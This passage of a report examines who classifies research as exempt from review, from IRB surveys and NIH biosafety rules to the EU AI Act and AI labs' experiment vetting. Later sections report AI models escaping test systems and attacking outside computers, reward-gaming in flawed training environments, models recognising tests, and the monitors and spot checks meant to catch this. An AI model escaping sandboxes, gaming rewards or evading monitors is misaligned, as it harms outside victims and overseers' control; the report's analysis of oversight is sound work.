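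An audit would not have been easy either, since many cases have no obvious right answer and two careful auditors could disagree about them. According to NIH's *QA QI vs. Research* (2026), the agency's IRB office decides case by case, after considering the project's purpose, risk and methods.

Wisconsin also limits self-certification. Its guide to research at veterans' hospitals bars investigators from certifying their own exemptions, in line with national policy for those hospitals.

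### Language models as classifiers

A language model can read the study's protocol, whereas the wizard relies on a researcher's answers to fixed questions. The model might therefore catch contradictions that Iowa State's staff look for by hand, such as an "anonymous" survey with personal reminders.

Few tests so far measure how often researchers or decision tools misclassify a study. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) reviews several papers on AI in ethics review. In one, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan found that language models could identify ethical issues in case studies, but were worse at assessing the risks to participants, the steps to reduce those risks and the use of placebos. Newer models may well do better. If the pattern holds, models should be better at classifying anonymous surveys, which mainly requires facts, than at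 deciding whether a leaked answer could damage someone's reputation.

*Streamlining research proposal review process with AI*, from the American Dental Association's ADA News, describes another test, closer to classification, in which investigators tried three AI platforms on 10 case studies. The platforms identified conflicts of interest and vulnerable populations, which exemption tools commonly cover, and gave guidance on the criteria for expedited review. But explaining the criteria is easier than applying them to a long protocol, and the article doesn't report how many studies each platform assigned to the wrong level of review.

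Ten cases would be too few, because a model that misclassified one study in four would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. The cases would also have to include several that look exempt but aren't, since a set of obviously risky studies wouldn't test whether the model wrongly exempts studies.

Developers might train a model on an IRB's past decisions, of which universities have thousands. *Chat-IRB?*, an essay in favor of models built for ethics review, recommends that IRBs periodically audit the stored decisions for bias before relying on them. A model trained on an overly strict university's decisions would recommend reviews of studies that should be exempt, yet it would appear very accurate if its developers tested it against the same university's rulings. The essay argues that a model is easier to monitor and correct than a biased reviewer. That may be true, but correcting the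 model still requires someone to know which past decisions were wrong.

### What nobody has measured

None of these studies gives an error rate for researchers who could start work as soon as they, or a form, declared a project exempt. To get one, a university would have to audit a random sample of projects that have already started. The auditors should read the questionnaires and check how the researchers store the data instead of relying on the researchers' descriptions.

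Even the largest audits don't report how often studies are wrongly classified as exempt. *Using Quality Indicators to Assess and Improve Human Research Protection Programs* (Tsan, Nguyen and Brooks, 2015) reports on audits at all 107 veterans' facilities that did research on people. In 2012 the auditors checked 4,249 protocols and found one that researchers had completed without IRB approval and four that they had started before approval. The published indicators don't include whether exempt studies qualified for exemption. A wrongly exempted study would presumably have raised no concern as long as its paperwork was in order.

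None of these studies has compared researchers, a tool and IRB staff on the same projects, with a separate panel to decide the right answers. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many wrong exemptions staff catch that a checklist would miss. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, says that satisfactory measures of the quality of IRB review remain elusive, but he distinguishes a board's ethical decisions from the administrative work around them, where correctness can be measured. Most exemption rulings look more like the administrative work. A panel that knew the federal rule could settle most of them and mark the rest as unclear.

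The comparison would need many studies that aren't exempt. If the tool wrongly exempted 10 out of 50 such projects, the estimated miss rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The panel could narrow the margin by adding more borderline and non-exempt projects, as long as it reported the two error rates separately. Adding 1,000 anonymous surveys would mostly improve the estimate of needless reviews.

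The harm from wrong exemptions is also unknown, because nobody seems to have followed the subjects of misclassified studies. Some of the 50 disputed studies in the pilot may have been harmless surveys that missed an exemption on a technicality, while one leaked file of named patients' drug use could do more damage than all the others combined. Tsan and colleagues similarly acknowledged that their 2015 audit data could not show whether programs that score well on their indicators protect people better.

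## How does self-classification work in biosafety and under the EU AI Act?

Two US biosafety regimes and the EU AI Act let whoever does the work classify it first. They differ mainly in who checks the classification, and none seems to have a published error rate. A wrongly exempted survey mostly puts its respondents at risk, but a mistake in a virology lab could infect people who have never heard of the experiment, and a misclassified hiring program could keep someone from getting a job without her knowing that software was involved.

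### Exempt genetic engineering

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, has guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) explains that they bind every institution that receives NIH money for such work. The guidelines sort experiments into six groups, III-A to III-F. For the first five, the researcher must notify or get approval from an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), the lab-safety counterpart of an IRB. Group III-F is exempt.

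The University of Richmond's *NIH section III designations* gives two examples of exempt work: handling DNA outside any organism or virus, and most experiments with K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. Breeding an existing line of genetically modified mice at the lowest containment level is also exempt and needs no registration, according to *Animal Experiment FAQs* (2017).

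Suppose a biologist wants to give K-12 a jellyfish gene that makes it glow. To classify the experiment, she needs to know which strain she has, what the gene does and how much she will grow, since cultures of more than 10 liters generally need approval. She can answer all of this before she starts. But she also has to check groups III-A, III-B and III-C. *FAQs Exempt Experiments* (2017) explains that an experiment in any of these groups is not exempt, even if it fits an exempt description. If she instead gave K-12 the gene for an extremely potent toxin, the experiment would not be exempt even though K-12 is harmless.

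These overrides work like the disqualifying questions in the universities' tools for human subjects research. They are easy to miss because a researcher who finds her strain on the exempt list may stop reading. The exempt list also has exceptions, which North Dakota State University (NDSU) points out to its researchers.

As with surveys, universities disagree about who should decide whether work is exempt. Tulane University's *Review Procedure* has the lead researcher make the initial decision, and the university's *Recombinant DNA Categories* puts only the five non-exempt groups under the committee's oversight. But Appalachian State University's *Biosafety Procedures* require researchers to register exempt work and wait until the committee's chair agrees that it is exempt, and the committee can demand safety changes first.

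Requiring approval of exempt work is easier to justify in biosafety than confirming that anonymous surveys are exempt. Exemption from the NIH Guidelines doesn't settle how a lab should contain an organism, and Richmond requires approval so that its committee can assess this. Registration also lets the safety office know what is in the building if something spills. However, a form that the researcher files on the day she starts would do that just as well. Oregon's less burdensome rule is to register any experiment whose category is unclear, but this only helps researchers who realize that they are unsure.

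Records of exemptions vary as much as the procedures, and nobody can count wrong exemptions from them. Researchers at Middle Tennessee State University claim an exemption on the *IBC Research Exemption Form* (2026), which also describes the groups that need approval. Elsewhere, a researcher's lab notebook may be the only record. Since June 2025, NIH has required committees to post their meeting minutes, but these won't include exempt experiments that never reach a committee.

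### NIH's plan to end most exemptions

A more basic problem is that the guidelines apply to a technique rather than a danger. They don't cover a lab that grows an unmodified bacterium that causes human disease, because the lab isn't using recombinant DNA. A lab that engineers harmless bacteria to glow is using it, so that lab has to work out whether it is exempt.

In August 2026, NIH proposed a replacement in its *Request for Comment* (2026) that would cover disease-causing agents, modified or not. It has three levels of oversight, and researchers need approval before starting work at any level. The riskiest work needs approval from both NIH and the researcher's committee. The lowest level includes work with modified versions of the safest class of microbes, well-characterized cell lines, and modified organisms at the lowest containment level. One committee member can approve this work or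 send it to the full committee.

NIH (2026) lists delegated review as a change from the current guidelines, which don't permit it. NIH also says the draft removes red tape for low-risk research. This is true for a researcher who now waits for a committee meeting, but the biologist with the glowing bacteria, who may not need permission today, would apparently need approval from one committee member. The draft also requires a new submission at least every three years.

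The draft would still leave some self-classification in place, because it covers only research with a "known or potential risk to human health". Someone has to decide whether a colony of modified mice, for example, poses such a risk. The draft's lists of responsibilities don't assign this decision to anyone, so it would presumably fall to the researcher.

The draft would at least produce better evidence. Institutions would have to report to NIH any research that started without a required approval, and post the report online. They could also send confidential accounts of near misses to a national data center. NIH promises not to use these accounts for enforcement unless the incident released something into the environment or infected someone in the lab. The comment period ended on October 19, 2026, and the current guidelines remain in force while NIH considers the draft.

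### Research that could make germs more dangerous

Some experiments could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious, intentionally or not. For more than a decade, US policy has had the researcher identify such work first and an institutional body confirm her answer. Under a 2014 policy, she checked whether she was using any of 15 listed agents and toxins, and whether the work could produce any of seven listed effects. A committee at her institution then verified her assessment and decided whether the work was "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that someone could readily misuse to do serious harm. A separate 2017 federal framework, P3CO, covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

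A 2024 policy was meant to combine the two. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it, but they took more than 14 months. According to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*, NIH in the meantime told everyone it funded to review their own ongoing research for dangerous work, so researchers still made the first classification.

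The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and allows funding for "potential" cases only after a federal review to make sure that they won't become dangerous ones. A proposal goes through these steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the proposal meets either definition and attests to her answer in writing.
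2. If it might, she and a review committee at her institution analyze the risks and benefits before she applies for funding. The committee has at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.
3. The institution attests that she has classified the proposal correctly, whether she answered yes or no. A designated official certifies that the application is accurate.
4. The funding agency checks the attestations for every proposal it is considering, and looks for cases that the researcher and institution missed.
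5. A single federal review body examines the potential cases and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

After that, the researcher has to keep checking, for as long as the project runs, whether the work is possibly dangerous gain-of-function research. If it is, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The first step is the hard part. To meet the definition, research must risk one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts, and also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The first condition alone would include a lot of ordinary biology, because a biological agent can be any microorganism that causes disease or spoils food. A food scientist who breeds a bread mold that survives longer on dry surfaces meets the first condition, because she has made an agent more stable. Only the second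 condition keeps her out of the federal review, and to apply it she has to predict effects on public health, farming or the economy.

Under the policy, an outcome counts as potential if scientists in the field would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and doesn't count if they would consider it possible but highly unlikely. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so two virologists could easily draw the line in different places.

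The researcher also has more at stake than someone who wants to skip a three-week wait. If she answers yes, she faces a long review and could lose the funding altogether. The penalties for a wrong answer are meant to offset this. She and her institution can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years, whether she lied about dangerous research or failed to recognize it. That should make people careful at the start, but a researcher who realizes in March that she should have reported something in January has a strong reason to keep quiet.

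The federal review body may also audit up to 25% of the negative attestations each year, chosen at random. This is more specific than anything in the university tools for exempt surveys, but "may" and "up to" would let the body audit none. Suppose researchers file 2,000 negative attestations in a year and four are wrong. A 25% audit would include one of the four on average, with about a one in three chance of including none. The agency's check of every proposal therefore matters more than the audit for catching rare and very dangerous mistakes.

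Little of this is in place yet. The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* keeps projects already identified as potential cases on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries as late as mid-November, still describes those projects as paused and advises institutions to watch for guidance.

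### What earlier reviews missed

In the best-known dispute over a possible missed case, researchers at Boston University in 2022 combined parts of two strains of the virus that causes COVID-19 and tested the result on mice. The Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) reports that the new strain was less lethal than the original. NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission, but it raised no public objection to several other experiments that it had funded itself. The article describes federal oversight under P3CO as seemingly haphazard.

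The case is mainly evidence that a university and its funder can read the same consequence-based rule differently. The rebuke doesn't show that the researchers misclassified their work, and the mild result doesn't show that skipping the federal review was right, because nobody could be sure of that result before the experiment.

Reason (2025) makes a different criticism, that the federal panel reviewing the riskiest proposals only ever saw a handful and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. Funding agencies chose which proposals to send, and would have kept doing so under the 2024 policy. There may have been few referrals because dangerous proposals are rare, or because agencies missed most of them. We can't tell which without a sample of the proposals that agencies didn't refer.

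The 2026 policy partly addresses this criticism. The review body will see both negative and positive attestations, so for the first time someone other than the funder could check them. But the funding agencies set up the body, and it only makes recommendations to them. The biosafety advocates described in Reason want independent oversight outside the funding department. That would take an act of Congress, as would extending the ban to privately funded work. For now, institutions that receive federal life sciences funds must report such work every year, while those without federal funds are only encouraged to follow the policy.

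The policy also mostly excludes purely computational research, such as using software to design a new virus without making it. If the researchers plan to build the virus, the policy covers the project. A White House group will monitor work that combines biology and AI.

### AI products in the EU

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if its intended use is on a list covering areas such as hiring, education, access to credit, policing and border control. Lawmakers expected this list to include some trivial software, so Article 6(3) lets the provider conclude that a listed system is not high-risk. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

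The system is high-risk if it poses a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by materially influencing a decision. To avoid that classification, it must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, spot patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

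Suppose a company sells software that converts job applications into a standard format. This is a narrow procedural task, so the company can probably exempt it. If the software also ranks the applicants, it is profiling them, and the company cannot exempt it, however small its influence. A harder case is software that highlights a few sentences in each application for a recruiter. This seems merely preparatory, but it could decide who gets an interview if the recruiter reads nothing else. The company therefore needs to know how recruiters will use the software to classify it correctly.

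Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before the product goes on the market, show the document to national authorities if they ask, and register the product in an EU database. The provider doesn't need anyone's approval, so the process closely resembles the one HHS describes for exempt surveys, in which researchers file a registration and then begin. A national authority that doubts the classification can investigate, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it for misclassifying the product to avoid them.

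The European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that has been in force since July 27, 2026. Lawmakers rejected this proposal, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that registration remains mandatory for exempted systems, though providers now have to submit less information.

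Keeping the register was probably the right choice, even though registering a product to say that the rules don't apply to it looks like needless paperwork, especially for small companies. A short entry takes much less work than meeting the obligations that the provider avoids. Without the register, the documentation would stay in the company's files until an authority asked for it, and authorities can't ask about products they don't know exist. Job applicants would be even less likely to find out about them.

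Critics can still object that the company has an obvious interest in the answer. The fines and the rule on profiling reduce this problem, but neither will have much effect unless authorities check some of the registered products. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also rely on the provider in another part of the high-risk definition, where it matters whether an AI system has a "safety function". That depends on the system's intended purpose "as determined by the provider". Software meant only to make a machine more efficient doesn't have a safety function.

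We can't yet say how often providers misclassify their systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the high-risk deadlines have moved to 2027 and 2028. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft when the amendments came out.

Article 6 classifies products, not experiments. The Act doesn't apply to AI developed solely for scientific research, or to most testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. If a team trains a model to attack computer networks and never releases it, Article 6 doesn't determine whether the experiment needs review.

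### Lists or judgments about consequences

| | NIH Guidelines | US policy of July 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 6(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the classifier must know | The host, the inserted DNA and the volume | Likely results and their effects on society | The intended use, and its influence on decisions |
| Record of a "no review" answer | A form at some universities, possibly nothing at others | A written attestation for each federal proposal | A written assessment and a database entry |
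| Who can overturn it | The biosafety committee or NIH | The institution or funding agency; the federal body can audit it | A national authority |
| Evidence of missed cases | No count | Disputed cases under earlier policies | None yet, as the duties start later |

Listed triggers have been easier to apply than rules that require judgment. A biologist can look up her strain, and anyone else who does should get the same answer. The main evidence about rules that require judgment is a dispute in which Boston University and the NIH, the largest US funder of biomedical research, disagreed about whether an experiment needed permission. There is little evidence overall, and no study seems to have given the same experiments to people using each kind of rule. The NIH exemptions also show that a list with enough exceptions is no longer easy to apply.

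The US government abandoned its list of pathogens because the list covered too little, not because people found it hard to use. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the earlier frameworks as built around a limited list, whereas the new one centers on what the research could lead to. A list of agents from 2014 could not have included the virus that causes COVID-19, so anyone who relied on it alone would have treated that virus as outside the policy.

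A rule can combine a list with the judgment of the researcher or provider, and which comes first matters. In the EU, the list puts a product in the high-risk group, and the provider needs a reason to take it out. A provider that can't decide whether its software influences decisions is safest leaving it in. Under the new US policy, the researcher has to make a judgment to bring her experiment into review. If she can't imagine how her mold would harm society, she will probably attest that it couldn't. The EU's order is therefore safer when people are unsure, as long as the list is broad enough to include the dangerous cases.

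Under NIH's draft biosafety policy, if the official tables don't assign a risk class or containment level to a new agent, the local committee can't approve the work until NIH has set one. The draft also warns that an agent's absence from the lists of dangerous microbes doesn't make it safe. Researchers who use familiar organisms can still look up the answer, so the policy keeps most of the convenience of a list. However, reviewing new agents takes NIH staff time, and a slow response could delay harmless work.

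## Who decides today whether an AI experiment needs review?

Researchers or their employers usually decide whether an AI experiment needs review. US policy on dangerous biology specifies who classifies a proposal and who checks the answer, but no comparable rule covers AI experiments in general. At most universities, AI work without human subjects doesn't need approval from an institutional review board (IRB). Conferences ask authors about risks after the experiments are done. AI companies write their own rules, and Anthropic and OpenAI tightened theirs considerably in 2026 after their models broke into outside computer systems during tests. Both have published many of the conditions that now trigger extra checks, but much less about who applies those conditions and how often those people make mistakes.

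### Where the human subjects rules fit badly

In July 2022 SACHRP, a committee that advised HHS on protecting research subjects, approved advice on AI research, which HHS still posts. The committee concluded that much of this research complies with the rules but doesn't necessarily protect the people whose data it uses. Researchers often reuse medical records or social media posts under the category 4 exemption for existing data. The government wrote that exemption before AI and very large datasets were common.

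Leaving out names also protects people less than it used to. Suppose a researcher combines anonymous shopping and location records to train a model that predicts which customers are pregnant. She never learns their names, but her model can identify pregnancies that they may not have told their families about. The committee asked whether "virtual subjects" like these differ meaningfully from people whose records include their names.

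It hardly matters who decides for these studies. A researcher who trains a model on a million public posts and declares the work exempt is probably right, and a university official who knew the rule would agree with her. Few AI studies need review, and the committee expected that an IRB would probably consider even those minimal risk, use expedited review and waive consent.

The committee was also concerned about harm to groups. A model that predicts who will repay a loan might disadvantage a whole neighborhood, including people whose data the researchers never used. The committee thought most IRBs would read the Common Rule's bar on weighing long-range effects as excluding such harms. Yet the rule lets IRBs count benefits to society. Similarly, the consent rules require a form to describe the benefits to others but only the risks to the subject.

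The committee wanted federal guidance so that HHS would consider harm to groups when it decides whether to fund AI projects. It feared that if universities dealt with these problems themselves, the result would be uneven rules that favor people who were already better protected. Its advice covers privacy, bias and fairness, but not a model that attacks computers during an experiment.

### Reviewing everything at Marymount

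Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* sets a much broader rule that any research using AI or machine learning must go to the IRB, whether or not it involves human subjects. The university expects that most of these projects may qualify for exemption, but researchers can't decide this for themselves.

A student who wants to train a model to write malicious software therefore has to tell someone first, even if she thinks the project is harmless. But a board that reviews AI experiments needs its own criteria, because the federal approval criteria wouldn't help it much with her project, and the exempt categories wouldn't help it clear a harmless one, such as testing a model on math problems.

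The rule also depends on what counts as using AI. An astronomer who sorts galaxy photographs with a standard image classifier presumably has to submit her project, and a historian who uses software to transcribe old letters might have to as well. SACHRP couldn't agree on a short framing of AI for its own advice, partly because people define the terms so loosely. Marymount's researchers have to decide whether their work uses AI before they submit anything, so they still do some of the classifying themselves.

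If nearly every project turns out to be ordinary, Marymount will do a lot of needless review, most of which file-and-begin registration would avoid.

### Emory's form for advanced AI

Emory University gives extra screening only to studies that use advanced AI. Huang (2026), a radiology researcher who reviews AI studies for the IRB, describes the process in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*. These are slides for research teams, and he notes that they aren't official policy. Researchers submit an AI form with their study plan, and the form separates advanced AI from conventional machine learning. If the screening raises a serious question about the AI, a human expert advises the IRB, and the IRB decides.

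To decide whether a problem with the AI concerns the IRB, Huang suggests asking whether it affects participants and whether it could change what the IRB requires. If a fixed model makes mistakes when outlining brain tumors on old MRI scans, the study's results may be wrong, but no patient's treatment changes. But if a chatbot makes a mistake while giving a participant unscripted advice about her cancer diagnosis, it could harm her.

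Expert review is usually appropriate in four situations:

- Participants talk to a generative AI system that has no fixed script.
- The AI influences diagnosis, treatment, eligibility or other decisions about participants.
- The AI can act on its own, or reach clinical systems or sensitive data, in a way that could affect participants, expose health records or escape human oversight.
- The team will distribute a model trained on identifiable information, and the model may reveal some of it.

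Most of these items are nearly factual, and a researcher can answer them from her plan. The first item on the form, whether the study uses advanced AI, is harder to apply consistently, so Huang tells researchers to name the actual method instead of calling it an "algorithm". The "advanced AI" label is also a rough guide to risk. A very simple formula that picks which patients enter a trial could affect them more than a sophisticated model that only analyzes old scans, although ordinary IRB review should still examine the formula's effects on participants.

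Emory's process examines only risks to human subjects, so it isn't designed to catch a project like the student's malicious software. Marymount would at least see that project, but to find it, reviewers would also have to go through projects like the astronomer's work on galaxies.

### Stanford's condition for funding

SACHRP's reading list includes a 2021 paper by Michael Bernstein and colleagues about Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which was designed for risks that IRBs leave out. Researchers who apply to a participating grant program write a short statement about how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of faculty from several fields reads the statement and may ask the researchers for changes or discuss the project with them. The researchers can't receive the grant until they complete the process.

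Here the institution decides, and applying for the money triggers the review. Nobody has to judge first whether a project is risky or counts as AI. The panel can also consider people outside the study.

In the first year, 58% of the researchers surveyed said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to use it again. That is encouraging, but the sample was small, and a changed design isn't necessarily safer. The survey also doesn't show how many dangerous projects the panel would miss. Projects with other funding don't go through the review, and a team writing its statement before the work starts can't anticipate everything it will try over the next two years.

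### Conference checklists

Many machine learning researchers first answer formal questions about risk when they submit a paper. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist by answering yes, no or not applicable to each question and briefly justifying the answer. Most questions concern the quality of the science, such as whether the paper describes its limitations. Authors must also state whether they discuss possible harm to society, have safeguards for releasing a model that could easily be misused, and obtained any IRB approval they needed.

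Authors use the checklist to classify their own research after they have done it. Reviewers can see the answers and refer a paper for a separate ethics review. A paper without the checklist is rejected, but answering "no" to a question isn't by itself grounds for rejection.

A conference can reject a paper or require its authors to discuss a danger they had ignored, but it can't stop an experiment that finished months earlier. Its reviewers also never see work that a company keeps private. The checklist may still affect future experiments a little, because researchers who know they will have to answer a question about IRB approval when they submit a paper have a reason to ask about approval before they start the experiment.

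No one seems to have published a count of how often authors answer the checklist wrongly. In 2024 NeurIPS tested a language model that gave volunteers feedback on their answers before they submitted. Most of those surveyed found it useful, but the organizers found that made-up justifications could improve the model's assessment. This shows that someone who reads only the checklist can be fooled, but it doesn't show that many authors lie. To measure accuracy, a conference would have to compare the answers for a random sample of papers with the authors' code, data and approval letters.

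### How Anthropic vets its training environments

Companies have to decide whether an experiment needs review far more often than a grant panel or a conference does. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. An RL environment consists of the tasks, the computer system the model works in and the scoring rules. Staff called environment owners build these environments, and a flawed environment can teach the model to cheat.

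According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had gone from using a few automated classifiers to automatically reviewing every environment, before and during training. If the system flags an environment, a person decides whether the flag is right. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were accumulating faster than staff could fix them.

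In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It set a common specification for environments and rewards, asked environment owners to test and repair their own work, and rebuilt the review process. Repaired environments could return to training only after a new certification. During the freeze the company flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

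The 10% is a rare published figure for how many flaws a second review can find in work that is already running. It differs from the true error rate because it omits flaws the review missed and may include mistaken flags. Most of these flaws probably looked like quality problems, but Anthropic has found that flawed environments contribute disproportionately to dangerous behavior in its models. Quality control at a company that trains models this way is therefore partly a review of risk.

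Anthropic also admits that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In these cases the institution, rather than the person who built the environment, wrongly exempted it. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, but it doesn't report how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed.

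After the incidents became known in July, the company paused "higher-risk" environments for unreleased models for several weeks. It then installed a classifier in them to detect escape attempts. By the end of August, most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review. The body of the post doesn't explain who classified environments as higher-risk or whether their owners had a say.

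The rules for outside testers are much clearer. A partner must follow a set of precautions if it runs cyber evaluations with its own software on an unreleased model whose cyber safeguards Anthropic has reduced. Anyone involved can check these conditions. The partner then has to:

- block internet access by default and verify the block before each evaluation;
- have the model try to break out of the test system, under close supervision, before the real test;
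- confirm that the task can be solved, since a model that can't finish a task may look for targets elsewhere;
- tell the model which targets and actions are allowed;
- monitor the model as it works, and stop if it goes outside those limits.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. Before the incidents, it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The office of Representative Casar, a member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began looking for such cases two days after OpenAI disclosed one. Spot checks can measure how often people misclassify experiments, but discovering months later that a model attacked someone's computer does little to help the victim.

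### What triggers extra checks at OpenAI

OpenAI bases its main rules on what a model can do. Its *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also do so during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

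This makes clear who decides about a model, but a team may run thousands of experiments on one model before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and under the EU AI Act, also applies mainly to models deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

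Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has added rules for the experiments themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets the first three rules in the table, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets the other two. Sol and the more capable Astra are OpenAI models.

| What the team wants to do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| RL training or evaluation with tools, using a model at least as capable as Sol | Automated monitoring |
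| Any use of Astra with tools | Automated monitoring |
| Work with Astra or cyber models, or any other cyber-related work | The strictest security safeguards |
| Frontier model training | No live internet access |
| Move a model from research to internal use, or from there to the public | A safety review |

A researcher can look up most of these answers, such as which model she is using and whether it has tools. She doesn't have to predict whether it will do harm. The company makes the hard judgment earlier, when it decides how capable a new model is, and tests can get this wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model after it failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. Anthropic also says its auditing before release did not show how badly its models could behave.

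OpenAI used to monitor mainly internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and left out some other training and testing that used tools. Its coverage is now wider, and the August post estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a good rule because uncertainty stops the experiment. The researchers still take part in the decision, but they can't keep the experiment running by saying that the evidence is unclear.

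OpenAI has also made it easier to overrule a research team. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, describes a central control that can stop further model output within 35 seconds of an order. The control works even if a team hasn't built a shutdown procedure into its experiment.

OpenAI also spot-checks what its first layer of monitoring passes. That layer uses quick tests of a model's internal activity, and a random 5% of what passes gets further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A sample that small can show over time that the first layer is missing problems, but it won't catch most of them. Frontier RL runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the quick tests and go straight to an AI reviewer.

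Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested the new system on records of its July incident. In those records, the system flagged the agents about 30 minutes after they escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into the company they attacked. This good result is the best evidence that the monitoring works, but it comes from one test on an attack that OpenAI already knew about when it expanded the system.

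### From rules to safety cases

OpenAI would like to go further and use safety cases, which are common in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. When review relies on a form, a project passes if it has none of the listed dangers, so a danger missing from the form can go unexamined. This is less likely with a safety case, because the team has to show that the project is safe.

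The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI published on September 29. They cover RL training but not deployment. OpenAI suggests that AI agents and people check training datasets, and that developers set thresholds for blocking a model that recognizes when it is being tested. It also recommends keeping unalterable records of what agents did, to help later audits.

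In September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. By November it had introduced them as a process, along with the safety reviews between stages. According to the November post, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, so its review doesn't appear to be automatic.

Requiring a full safety case for every small experiment would bring back needless review on a large scale. A safety case makes more sense for a major training run, where the cost of the run and the possible damage justify a few weeks of argument. Someone would still have to decide which experiments are big or dangerous enough to need one.

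### Who checks the companies

The companies' August posts leave out much of what an outsider would want to know about these decisions. After its July incident, OpenAI considered each paused workload individually before letting it resume, but it doesn't say who decided or how many it refused. Anthropic doesn't describe the qualifications of the people who judge flags, or say whether they answer to the teams that want to use the environments. Neither post gives the share of experiments the company first treated as ordinary and later reclassified.

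Without these figures, we can't compare the companies' accuracy with that of a university's exemption form. The rules may also work less well in practice than their wording suggests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats for about eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026, but readers could not have learned of it from a written policy alone.

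In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading AI company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

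The evaluators Amodei describes would check the companies' work but wouldn't approve experiments. A researcher who labels an environment as ordinary would still need only her employer's agreement. But an evaluator with good access could read a random sample of those labels and estimate how many were wrong, which outsiders can't do from the companies' posts.

How much access the evaluators have is in dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary from December 2026, welcomes the companies' decision to let evaluators in but says they haven't provided the full access they promised. He attributes this partly to the companies' wish to protect intellectual property. That is a real difficulty, because someone who can see every training environment can also see much of what makes a company's models competitive. An evaluator who only checks classifications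 might need less, such as a complete list of experiments, the label on each one, and the right to inspect any 50 of them.

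## How can dangerous AI work be classed as ordinary?

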